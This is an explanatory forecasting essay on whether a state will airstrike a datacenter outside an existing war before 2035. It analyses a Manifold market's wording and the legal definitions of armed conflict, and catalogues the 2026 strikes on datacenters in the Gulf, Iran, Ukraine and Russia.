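# Will a Military Airstrike Hit a Datacenter Outside an Existing War Before 2035?

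## What exactly is being forecast?

The forecast is whether a military will deliberately hit a datacenter from the air, outside an existing war, before 1 January 2035. Datacenters house the servers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence. Armed forces began hitting them from the air in the 2020s, first in Ukraine and later in Iran and the Gulf states, during wars that were already going on. A strike outside an existing war is harder to forecast, and the forecast depends unusually heavily on how one reads the question.

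This question comes from *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?*, a prediction market that Isaac King created on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. The price of a YES bet is treated as the crowd's estimate of the probability, and the question's writer normally decides the outcome. King's description requires "an attack on a datacenter specifically" and excludes attacks that are part of an existing conflict targeting "lots of things, including datacenters". He did not define "datacenter", "airstrike" or "conflict".

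### Where the exclusion came from

King's first version of the question did not exclude strikes in an existing war. A trader called MartinModrak commented that a strike on a datacenter seemed to have happened in Ukraine already, and expected another soon. The comment linked to a 2022 article with a photograph of a damaged datacenter belonging to Kyivstar, a Ukrainian telecoms company. King replied that maybe he should have ruled out strikes in an existing war. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that states should be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter to enforce a ban on advanced AI. Another trader, Lovre, had bet with that proposal in mind and would not have made the same bet on ordinary wartime bombing. King edited the description and offered to cover the losses.

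One commenter suggested basing the outcome on the attacker's stated reason instead, since King might otherwise face "the difficult discussion on what is a war". Some markets work that way. Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked* requires a widespread consensus that the attackers meant to limit the risks of AI, so an army bombing a rival's servers for military advantage would not count. King kept the existence of a conflict as his test, and by April 2026 his traders were debating what counts as a war.

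### The terms

For this forecast, a datacenter is a building or campus whose main purpose is to house servers, whether for ordinary cloud services or for AI. This is a shorter version of the definition in the international technical standard for datacenters, which is reproduced by SSHOC, a vocabulary service for researchers. The standard describes a structure or group of structures dedicated to housing, connecting and running computing and network equipment, together with the power supply and environmental controls. Because the structure must be "dedicated" to this purpose, a ministry with a server room in the basement doesn't count, and neither does a separate power station nearby.

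King's question does not require that the servers run AI. Other questions do, and that requirement can change how they resolve. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* (2026) does not exclude existing wars, but the Amazon datacenters that Iranian drones hit in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 do not satisfy it because they were general cloud facilities.

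An airstrike here means an attack by a state's armed forces with aircraft, missiles or armed drones. MartinModrak noted early on that a definition without cruise missiles and drones would exclude much of what happens in Ukraine. It would also exclude most of the ways a state might now attack a distant building. Cyberattacks, sabotage on the ground and artillery don't count, and neither do munitions that never reach their target, since King has said that a datacenter counts once it is "actually hit". Real-money contracts have similar rules. The Rio Times' *Iran Strike-Pause Odds Rise to 94.5%* (2026) describes one on the exchange Polymarket that covers American air and surface-to-surface missile strikes on Iran but excludes naval gunfire, cyber operations and anything the defenders intercept.

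The strike must also be deliberate, meaning that the attacker chose the datacenter as the target. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this is so. Lawyers writing for Just Security, a journal of law and national security, could not say whether the weapon in one of the Iranian attacks on Amazon's facilities was aimed at the datacenter and narrowly missed, or was aimed at something else. The datacenter was damaged either way, but only a near miss would meet this condition.

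A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Forecasters start from it and then adjust for whatever is special about the present. The set of past cases they count is called the reference class. They have to settle the wording of the question before calculating a base rate, because the wording determines which cases belong in that set. Armies have hit a fair number of datacenters during wars, but hardly any in attacks between countries that were not already fighting, so a forecaster who counts only the second kind must also draw on attacks against other targets, such as nuclear reactors.

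### When does a conflict already exist?

The standard guide to the legal test is *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), an opinion paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. An armed conflict between states exists as soon as one of them resorts to armed force against another, a definition that comes from the 1995 Tadić decision of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Nobody has to declare war, and the fighting need not last long or kill many people. One state's attack on another's territory or infrastructure is enough, even if the other state doesn't fight back, provided that the attack is hostile and not accidental. The US Defense Department takes the same view in its manual, as Just Security's *Is the United States (Still) at War?* (2026) points out.

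If this test were applied at the moment of impact, hardly anything could count in King's market. The first missile to hit a foreign datacenter would itself start an armed conflict, so every such strike would take place within one. "Existing" therefore has to mean that the conflict already existed before the attacker began its attack.

The end of a conflict is harder to date. The ICRC looks for a "general close of military operations", when fighting and hostile military movements have both stopped and the situation is stable enough to reasonably conclude that they are unlikely to resume. A ceasefire only suspends a conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Application of Jus ad Bellum during an Ongoing International Armed Conflict* quotes a Red Cross commentary that the absence of fighting is generally a lull when states keep troops on alert or mobilise reservists.

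An American raid on a datacenter next year would start a new armed conflict in Venezuela but would be part of an existing one in Iran. US forces attacked Venezuela on 3 January 2026 to seize its president, Nicolás Maduro, which started an armed conflict between the two states. By March the US embassy in Caracas had reopened, and in May Just Security judged that the conflict was over. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and both sides kept exchanging fire after a shaky ceasefire in the spring. As of 29 November, the last confirmed American strike that The Rio Times could find was on a missile site on Qeshm Island twelve days earlier.

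Even the start date of the Iran war is disputed. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum by its legal adviser, presents the February attack as the latest round of a conflict that had been going on for years and "at the very least" since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days. This argument helped the government, which could say that it needed no new justification for using force if the conflict had never stopped. Lewis and Zengerle (2026), in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*, noted that the statement came out days before a deadline for obtaining approval for the war. Just Security's rebuttal, *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), points out that President Trump had announced an "Official END" to the June war,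 and that in October 2025 the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. It also argues that the memorandum confuses the rules on whether a conflict exists with the separate rules on whether a state may use force.

The objection about the use of force is strong, but it does not settle when the conflict began. On the narrower question of whether a conflict was still open in February, Just Security's explainer on how wars end found the State Department's account persuasive, at least for a conflict going back to June 2025. This matters for forecasting because governments can have reasons to describe a new war as part of an old one, and when the two states have a long record of hostility, some lawyers will usually agree.

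### Three readings, six cases

King's sentence can be read in at least three ways. On the strict reading, a strike counts only if the parties were not already in armed conflict and the operation was meant to hit the datacenter. On the new-war reading, a strike that singles out a datacenter also counts if it comes during a war that began after the forecast was made. On the broad reading, any strike that singles out a datacenter counts, even in a long-running war, and the exclusion rules out only datacenters hit because the whole district was being bombed. A qualifying strike is one that would make the forecast come true on a given reading.

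| Case | Strict | New-war | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on air defences clear the way for a strike on a datacenter, the real aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state bombs a chip factory | No | No | No |
| A datacenter is singled out in the fifth week of a wider war | No | Yes, if the war began after the forecast | Yes |
| A datacenter is singled out when fighting resumes after a ceasefire | No | Yes, if the war began after the forecast | Yes |
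| A government bombs a datacenter on its own soil, with no civil war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An independent armed group attacks a datacenter with drones | No | No | No |

A trader asked King about a conflict that opens with attacks on air defences so that a datacenter can then be struck. King ruled that this counts if the datacenter was the later intended target, even though under the legal test the conflict would already be hours or days old when the bombs hit the servers. He evidently cares what the operation is for, which is why the strict reading includes a condition about purpose. He was less firm about chip factories. When asked about the plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, he was "inclined to say no". That seems right, since a factory that makes processors doesn't house servers, even if losing it would slow AI down.

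The readings differ on a datacenter hit in the fifth week of a war. A war over territory or missiles does not become an operation against a datacenter just because the attackers reach one on their target list in week five. If they went to war to destroy the datacenter and needed five weeks to reach it, King's reply about air defences would apply, and the strict answer in the table would change to yes. Few wars will have such a simple purpose, and outsiders would have to infer it from what the attacker announced and what else it bombed.

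Fighting that resumes after a ceasefire belongs to the old conflict. Polymarket's contract on Iran defines an "effective ceasefire" as fourteen days without an American strike. That definition is sensible for betting, but two weeks without strikes do not legally end a conflict. If American aircraft hit an Iranian datacenter in early 2027 after a winter without strikes, the strict answer would still very probably be no.

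King's wording does not require the strike to cross a border. A government that sent its air force against an AI company's servers on its own territory would be attacking a datacenter specifically, and outside any existing conflict. The strike would not start an armed conflict either, because the ICRC recognises one inside a state only where the non-state side is an organised armed group and the violence is intense, and it thinks a single use of force is extremely unlikely to reach that level. The same applies to a foreign strike that the host government has consented to.

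The definition of an airstrike used here excludes attacks by armed groups, because they are not a state's armed forces, unless a state has "overall control" of the group. Lawyers say a state has this control if it equips and finances the group and also helps plan its operations, and they treat the group's attacks as the state's own. A drone launched by such a militia could therefore qualify. King's description does not use the word "military", so he could count attacks by independent groups that the table excludes.

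Legal labels also don't always match King's words when a war spills over. Iran's attacks on datacenters in the Emirates and Bahrain were part of its wider retaliation, so in ordinary English they were part of an existing conflict, though a lawyer could have described separate armed conflicts between Iran and each of those states. The condition about purpose excludes the attacks from the strict reading even if someone argues that the Emirates and Iran had been at peace a few days before.

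### The dispute over Sharif University

This became a practical issue on 6 April 2026, a little over five weeks into the Iran war, when an American-Israeli strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The next day, a trader called Kingfisher told King that the market should resolve YES.

Kingfisher's case is better than it first looks. Several news outlets, mostly relaying Iranian agencies, had specifically reported that the strike hit the computing centre and its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. In an open letter from Sharif University of Technology (2026), the university's president also described a "direct" airstrike on the centre that destroyed servers and decades of research data. Kingfisher took the exclusion to cover only incidental damage, as when a datacenter is lost to carpet bombing. If it covered everything that happens in a war, a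 strike would count only if a datacenter was the very first target, and no air force would begin there, because it has to deal with air defences first. The attackers had reached Sharif within about five weeks, after spending about three of those weeks largely on air defences, so it must have ranked high among their targets.

The best reply to Kingfisher came from another trader, who pointed out that under Kingfisher's interpretation the attacks in Ukraine would have met the criteria long ago. King added the exclusion because of Ukraine, so he can hardly have meant for those attacks to count.

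The campaign around the strike also fits the phrase "lots of things". Hearst (2026), reporting for Middle East Eye, counted about 30 Iranian universities that had come under fire. According to the state media reports in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), the strike on Sharif also damaged a mosque and laboratories, and Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure in Iranian academic institutions. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) adds that the United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned Sharif over alleged work with Iranian military and nuclear bodies. Business Today (2026), citing reports based on Israeli officials, describes the intended targets as facilities believed to be linked to Iran's military. Somebody may still have picked the computing centre on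 purpose, but these reports make it hard to argue that the war was about it.

Going by what King wrote, the NO side has the stronger argument. Kingfisher's worry that a strict exclusion would leave nothing to forecast is fair, but King had already dealt with it in a reply that accepted preliminary attacks on air defences. In that reply he asked for a conflict whose intended target is the datacenter. The US State Department gives the objectives of the Iran war as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and preventing it from ever having nuclear weapons. A university's servers are at most a minor item under "other security infrastructure". The speed with which the attackers reached Sharif does not help the YES side much either, since one trader took it instead as a sign that they had run out of better targets.

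The case would still have been hard to decide under a rule about motive. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* depends on the attacker's purpose, and Kingfisher also asked its creator to resolve it YES because of the Sharif bombing. The creator agreed that nobody had bombed the university out of fear that AI might end humanity, but thought the attackers did mean to oppose AI development, "just specifically Iranian AI development". On 17 April the creator was still undecided.

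As of 9 May 2026, King had not ruled on Sharif. His market was still open, with YES at 68%, and its description was still the same single sentence.

### Which reading comes first

The strict reading is the primary one from here on. It is the only one of the three that fits both the edit King made after Kyivstar and his later reply about air defences, and the event it describes has not clearly happened yet. The broad reading leaves little to forecast, since Sharif very probably met it in April 2026.

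The other two readings still need their own answers, because King alone decides how his market resolves and he may be more lenient than his text. The 68% price also makes more sense if many traders expect him to be. The answer under the new-war reading depends on the starting date. If we count from the market's opening in 2023, the Iran war is new unless we accept the State Department's longest version of its history, and Sharif has probably already settled the question. For someone forecasting in December 2026, the Iran war is old, and a qualifying strike would have to come in a war that has not yet started.

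## Which datacenters have been struck, and in what circumstances?

Armed forces bombed communications buildings long before they bombed datacenters. In 1991 the American-led coalition struck telephone exchanges in Baghdad to cut Iraq's commanders off from their troops. NATO hit the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade in April 1999, killing 16 people, and defended the attack partly by arguing that the broadcaster's network also carried military communications. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. None of these buildings was a datacenter, and in each case the fighting had already begun. Most of the states that hit datacenters in 2026 have made an argument similar to NATO's, saying that the enemy's forces also used the servers.

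Russia seems to have been the first to hit an actual datacenter. The Conflict and Environment Observatory's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a June 2022 Microsoft report that Ukrainian government datacenters had been among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles that year. The photograph of Kyivstar's damaged datacenter, which led Isaac King to reword his market, also appeared in 2022. Neither case drew much attention. Nearly all documented strikes come from 2026, but a CNN article that August, republished as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), was wrong to call physical attacks on datacenters "unique to 2026", since these two cases date from 2022.

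### Iran and the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion close to a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, splits each of its regions into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more datacenters with their own power, cooling and network links. It designs each region to survive the loss of one zone. The Emirates region lost two of its three zones at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and the Bahrain region lost one. The outages affected the ride-hailing firm Careem, two payments companies and several big Emirati banks.

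AWS described structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted two days later. That month, Emily Harding's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive, but the damage turned out to be worse than moderate.

Iran's intended targets are harder to establish. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missile programme, said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military workloads there. AWS declined to comment. But Bahrain is the only one of the three sites that no drone hit directly, and if the drone was heading for something else, the IRGC described an accident as a deliberate strike.

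The physical evidence of deliberate targeting is stronger for the two Emirati sites. Both took direct hits on the same day, which is hard to put down to chance because AWS deliberately keeps the sites apart. A single hit would have proved little, since Iran launched thousands of drones at the Emirates over the following ten weeks and some of its munitions landed on hotels and airports. Some researchers have suggested that Gulf datacenters were targets of opportunity, since they are large, fragile and have no air defences of their own. That would still make the strikes deliberate, because Iran would have chosen the datacenters for being easy to hit.

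The IRGC's reason may also have been factually weak. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said that the government keeps its more sensitive cloud workloads inside the United States, and that the strikes could at most have affected "contractor and non-operational data".

Ten days later, a missile hit a datacenter in Tehran. The building belongs to the IT subsidiary of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of Iran's army and the IRGC. The missile struck the lower and underground floors at about one in the morning on 11 March, according to Gooya News' *حمله موشکی به دیتاسنتر بانک سپه، واکنش تند قرارگاه خاتم الانبیا* (2026), a Persian-language account that includes the bank's statement. Iranian state media said at least one employee on night duty died. Technical teams were reportedly working an extra shift in the building because of recent cyber disruption.

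Iran blamed the United States and Israel jointly. The motive has to be inferred from the bank's customers and the timing, which suggests that the attacker may have wanted to stop soldiers' wages. The Yeshiva World's *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center, Potentially Disrupting Pay*, relaying the broadcaster Iran International, reported that the missile hit while the bank was processing military pay. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah and another state lender the day before. The missile's effect is less clear. CSIS credits it with disrupting the payments, but online banking had been failing since the cyberattack. The bank said it had restored all its services before the missile struck, while other reports said the earlier problems continued into Wednesday.

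It is also uncertain whether the building counts as a datacenter. The Reuters report in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) calls it an "administrative building". If it was mainly offices with servers in the basement, it would fall outside the definition used here. It probably counts, though, because the Persian account describes it as the bank's datacenter building and the bank called it one of its vital buildings.

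Iran promised to retaliate against banks, and an IRGC-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 American technology sites in the Middle East. The next strikes affected AWS's Bahrain region, but the record is incomplete. On 23 March Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted the region. New Kerala's *Drone Strikes Hit Amazon's Bahrain Cloud Hub Amid Middle East Conflict* notes that Amazon did not say whether a drone had hit the site or come down nearby. Amazon's own notice, *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, does not mention drones.

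On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The strike was probably deliberate, because Amazon had been on the March list, which included five AWS sites, and this was at least the fourth attack on its Gulf infrastructure. A day before the strike, the IRGC had also named 18 companies as legitimate targets and set a deadline of 8 p.m. on 1 April, accusing American technology and AI companies of helping to design and track "terror targets". However, Amazon is not among the 18 names listed in News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google*.

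Oracle was among the 18. Iranian state media reported a hit on an Oracle datacenter in Dubai on 2 April, but News Ghana gives no other source for it, so a forecaster should not count it until someone confirms it.

The next strike hit Sharif University of Technology. Iran's Fars News Agency dated it to the evening of Sunday 5 April, a day before most of the world read about it, according to News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). Nobody was reported hurt. The datacenter hosted thousands of digital services, including Iran's national AI platform, which the government had unveiled in early 2025 after bringing its domestic AI projects together there. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* quotes the country's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, as saying the attackers used bunker-buster bombs. These are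 heavy weapons for hardened or buried targets. If Aref, who was not a neutral witness, was right, the attackers had planned the strike on that building with some care.

Business Today cited reports that computing and AI systems tied to defence work "may have been" the strike's intended target, and noted that Israel had released no detailed evidence about the facilities inside the university. Kingfisher and others have argued over whether this strike should settle King's market. The strike is one of only two known to have hit a country's main AI hardware. The other hit Yandex's supercomputers in October.

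A ceasefire took hold on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a Pakistan-brokered memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed. On 21 July the IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. Altawell (2026) reported in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify the claim that day.

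Two weeks later CNN reported the attack as fact and described satellite images of extensive damage, though it did not separate July's damage from that of earlier attacks. The same article dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, which cannot be right, since AWS had reported damage there in early March. The IRGC said it attacked because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) adds a more immediate reason, retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin in south-western Iran.

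The July strike is odd as a military operation because it cannot have interrupted much. The loss of a second availability zone had taken the whole Bahrain region offline in April, and most customers had left before then. Iran may not have known how little was still running, or it may have cared more about publicly punishing an American company, and a site it had already hit was a convenient target for that.

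In its final assessment of the losses on 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the region was designed to withstand, AWS said in the update quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Meanwhile, the Emirates began revising the plans for a large AI datacenter and considered spreading it over several sites or putting parts of it underground.

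### Kyiv

Russia had been damaging Ukrainian telecoms for years before one of its attacks hit an important datacenter in Kyiv on 2 July 2026, disrupting several internet providers. In September, Russia began a campaign specifically against datacenters. "They have started taking it out systematically," Anatolii Frolenkov of the internet exchange 1-IX said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*.

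On 23 and 24 September, Russian drones and missiles hit datacenters and network hubs across Kyiv, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. The provider UTELS lost power at the datacenter that housed its core equipment. Crazy Network reported damage to a central traffic exchange, which cut internet and telephone service as far away as the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions. CityHost lost equipment in a Kyiv datacenter, and Etherlink had to move the core of its network.

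Russia's Defence Ministry claimed strikes on two of the buildings, New-Telco and United DC. It said New-Telco carried internet traffic for Ukraine's Defence Ministry and United DC supplied communications and data processing to Ukrainian security agencies. Realtid's *Datacenter är Rysslands nya mål i Ukraina*, a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, says Russia gave a similar reason for attacking infrastructure used by Kyivstar and the datacenter operator Parkovy. Independent reporters could not verify what the New-Telco and United DC sites did for the military. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called them critical civilian infrastructure and said people depended on them for warnings of incoming missiles and drones.

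Accounts of the customers differ, but there is little doubt that Russia struck these buildings deliberately, because it said it had chosen them and gave its reason. For Bank Sepah, an outside observer has to infer intent from fragmentary evidence, and for the first AWS strike in Bahrain the evidence conflicts.

The damage varied widely between companies, mostly because of where each kept its backups. The hosting company MiroHost lost its entire Kyiv datacenter in a strike on 23 September, while its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reported in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* that only about one customer in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia for such an event. Frolenkov said that reserving capacity in this way is expensive and that many Ukrainian providers have not done it.

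In late September, the Kyiv Independent reported that outages were significant but still scattered. By 8 October, Russia had hit at least eight major datacenters in Kyiv, and The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) reported widespread blackouts.

### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine responded to the September raid fifteen days later, when its drones set fire to a Yandex datacenter in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night of 7–8 October. Yandex is Russia's largest search and cloud company. The Moscow Times called it the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022. Yandex shut the site down, and one zone of its cloud service became completely unavailable. Users had problems with the websites of Russian Railways, several media outlets and the classified-ads service Avito. Yandex's shares fell by more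 than 3.4% that morning. No casualties were reported.

Drones hit three Yandex datacenters in four days, too many for the strikes to have been accidental. After Sasovo, they damaged the company's Kaluga site on 9 October, knocking out several of its modules, and struck its Vladimir datacenter on 11 October. The Sasovo strike alone would have left some doubt about the target, because that datacenter stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that Ukraine might well have wanted to hit. The strike was also part of a much larger raid, in which Russia's Defence Ministry said it shot down 399 drones over 18 regions and Crimea.

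The Sasovo datacenter opened in 2014 with room for tens of thousands of servers, and it housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex develops and trains its AI models, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Yandex had called Kaluga its most powerful datacenter in Russia. The company designed it for more than 3,800 server racks and 63 megawatts, and the grid operator connected it in 2024 with a maximum of 49 megawatts. Yandex seems to have partly anticipated such attacks. Its online maps blur the satellite images of its four cloud datacenters, and searching for their addresses does not reveal what stands there. The news outlet Verstka discovered this on the day of the Sasovo strike, but it is not publicly known when the blurring began.

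On 14 October Ukrainian drones attacked a large datacenter in the Saratov region that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. A senior executive said the attack had not affected operations. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the site was still under construction, which makes the executive's claim more plausible. An unfinished datacenter is a borderline case under the definition used here. It should probably count because it is meant to house servers, even if none have arrived, but someone who reads King's question literally could disagree.

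Ukraine's reasons were partly military and partly retaliatory. The strikes were meant to disrupt services that Russia uses for military planning and communications, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an Armenian-language report. Kyiv also pointed out that Moscow had repeatedly attacked Ukraine's digital infrastructure, and a senior official familiar with the operation said anonymously that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians they could do the same to them.

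The choice of target supports that explanation. Ukraine had been flying drones deep into Russia for years without a confirmed strike on a datacenter, then hit four within a week, soon after Russia had done the same in Kyiv. Something similar may have happened in the Iran war. CNN describes the American attack on an Iranian datacenter as a response to Iran's attacks in the Gulf, and the Bank Sepah strike came ten days after the first of those attacks. The evidence is weaker in this case because the bank was an attractive target for other reasons.

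The consequences in Russia reached well beyond Yandex. For a while people could not check their bank balances, pay for shopping or transfer money, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, and users in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia complained about Yandex's taxi app. Analysts also noticed less activity from networks of bots that spread Russian propaganda.

Oleg Shakirov, who studies cyber policy, said in mid-October that nobody knew how badly the sites were damaged, but that the damage was probably considerable because two of the datacenters were still switched off. Russia has to import most of the replacement equipment despite sanctions. Mint reports that the Yandex sites held three supercomputers built with Nvidia's A100 processors, an American design that Russia has struggled to buy since 2022.

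### How many strikes?

Sources disagree even on how many datacenters have been hit in Russia. Most accounts from October describe four sites, three of Yandex's and one of Sberbank's. LB.ua counts six of the twelve large datacenters run by Yandex, Sberbank and the internet company VK, but it lists only four that the companies have admitted were hit, in the Ryazan, Kaluga, Vladimir and Saratov regions. It also mentions disruption to VK's services in the Leningrad region, which is weak evidence of a hit there because services can fail when a datacenter somewhere else goes down. Russian companies have reasons to underreport hits and Ukrainian outlets have reasons to overreport them, so the best summary is four confirmed sites and possibly six.

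The most widely used total is NBC News's count of 27 attacks on datacenters as of 17 October 2026. CEOBS calls this estimate conservative and says that more attacks have followed, but does not give the criteria behind it. The criteria matter because a count of attacks can include the same building several times, as with Amazon in Bahrain, or include network hubs that are not datacenters. In Kyiv it is easy to count one building more than once, because several of the affected companies kept their equipment in datacenters that others may also have used.

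The individual reports add up to about 21 strikes. Eight were in the Iran war: two on AWS in the Emirates, four on or near AWS in Bahrain, and one each on Bank Sepah and Sharif. Russia's attacks on Kyiv add at least nine, including the one in July, and Ukraine's attacks on Russia add four. Including the disputed Oracle strike and LB.ua's two extra Russian sites would bring the total to 24, and the September attacks on Kyivstar's infrastructure could account for much of the rest of NBC's figure. That figure is believable as a count of attacks, but it probably includes some whose target or intent is doubtful.

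Treating the 27 attacks as independent events would make the next one look much more predictable than it is, especially if it has to happen somewhere else. Twelve of the 21 strikes fell in about three weeks, between 23 September and 14 October, and came from two linked campaigns. The attacks resulted from only four or five separate decisions to start attacking datacenters: one by Iran, one by the United States and Israel, one by Ukraine, and one or two by Russia, depending on whether the 2022 strike belongs with the later campaign.

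### The record under the three readings

None of these strikes satisfies the strict reading, because every attacker was already at war and none had gone to war to destroy a datacenter. The suspected arson attempt at a datacenter in Vilnius on 18 October was outside the war zones, but it does not qualify because it involved no aircraft, missile or drone.

The attack on AWS in the Emirates comes closest to meeting the condition about timing. Iran's first missiles and drones reached the country at about midday on 28 February, less than a day before the drones hit AWS. Even if the AWS sites had been Iran's first targets there, the attack would still have failed the condition about purpose. The case shows that a state will hit a datacenter because of who owns the servers, even in a country that has not attacked that state. But Iran did so only once it was already fighting the owner's government.

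No state has yet begun a war by striking a datacenter. Iran first struck one on the second day of fighting, and the United States and Israel first struck one on the twelfth. Ukraine first struck one more than four and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion.

Under the new-war reading, the table treats a war as new if it started after King's market opened in 2023, so the Iran war counts and the war in Ukraine does not. For a forecast made in December 2026, the cutoff would move to that date and every entry in the column would be "no".

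| Strike | Attacker and weapon | Singled out? | Strict | New-war (from 2023) | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government datacenter, 2022 | Russia, cruise missile | Probably | No | No | Fits, but predates the market |
| AWS in the Emirates, 1 March 2026 | Iran, drones | Probably | No | Probably | Probably |
| AWS in Bahrain, 1 March | Iran, drone that landed nearby | Uncertain | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
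| Bank Sepah, 11 March | United States or Israel, missile | Very probably | No | Probably, if the building counts | Probably, if the building counts |
| AWS in Bahrain, 23 March | Iran, drones | Uncertain | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| AWS in Bahrain, 1 April | Iran, weapon unclear | Probably | No | Probably | Probably |
| Sharif University, 5 April | United States and Israel, bombs | Very probably | No | Very probably | Very probably |
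| AWS in Bahrain, 21 July | Iran, cruise missiles | Yes, by its own account | No | Very probably | Very probably |
| New-Telco and United DC, 23 September | Russia, drones | Yes, by its own account | No | No | Yes |
| Three Yandex sites, 8, 9 and 11 October | Ukraine, drones | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sberbank site, 14 October | Ukraine, drones | Yes | No | No | Probably, though unfinished |

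## What does a state gain by striking a datacenter?

Analysts name six gains: disabling an enemy's military computing, damaging its economy, pressuring its allies and their investors, retaliating for a similar attack, slowing its AI industry, and disrupting its propaganda. States already at war carried out all the datacenter strikes of 2026. To forecast a strike outside an existing war, we need to know whether those strikes produced any of these gains and whether a state at peace would want them.

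Datacenters attract attackers because they are large, immovable, expensive and slow to replace, especially where chips are scarce or under sanctions. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those that train the most advanced AI can be much bigger, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. One building may also serve many organisations, so an attacker harms all of them at once, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

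Nearly all of this is also true of an oil refinery, but data can be moved even though a datacenter can't, as CSIS observed in March. When a refinery burns, its output stops, whereas a bank that keeps copies of its data elsewhere can start again on other servers. How much attackers gained in 2026 depended mostly on how quickly their victims made that switch.

### Military computing

Armies now do some of their work on commercial servers. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and AWS hosts the American military's Maven Smart System, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the US military also runs the AI model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. In principle, a missile that destroyed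 the right servers would deprive commanders of these tools until somebody restarted them elsewhere.

There is no public evidence that this happened in the Gulf. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions, but American rules make a serious loss unlikely. The United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on Defense Department bases. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, quoted in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, adds that moving such data to the Gulf would have needed special authorisation, and that no such authorisation was known. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon also has cloud regions that no other customer uses, and those whose locations Microsoft and Oracle have disclosed are all in the United States. Bahrain's government probably had more to lose in Bahrain than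 any other government, because it had moved about 85% of its data to the AWS region there.

According to RUSI, it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these sites, so it would have had little confidence that hitting them would weaken either military. Iranian media said the Bahrain attack was meant to "identify the role" of such centres in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this means Iran attacked the site to see what would stop working. An attacker would learn little that way, because cloud companies can move work between sites without telling anyone.

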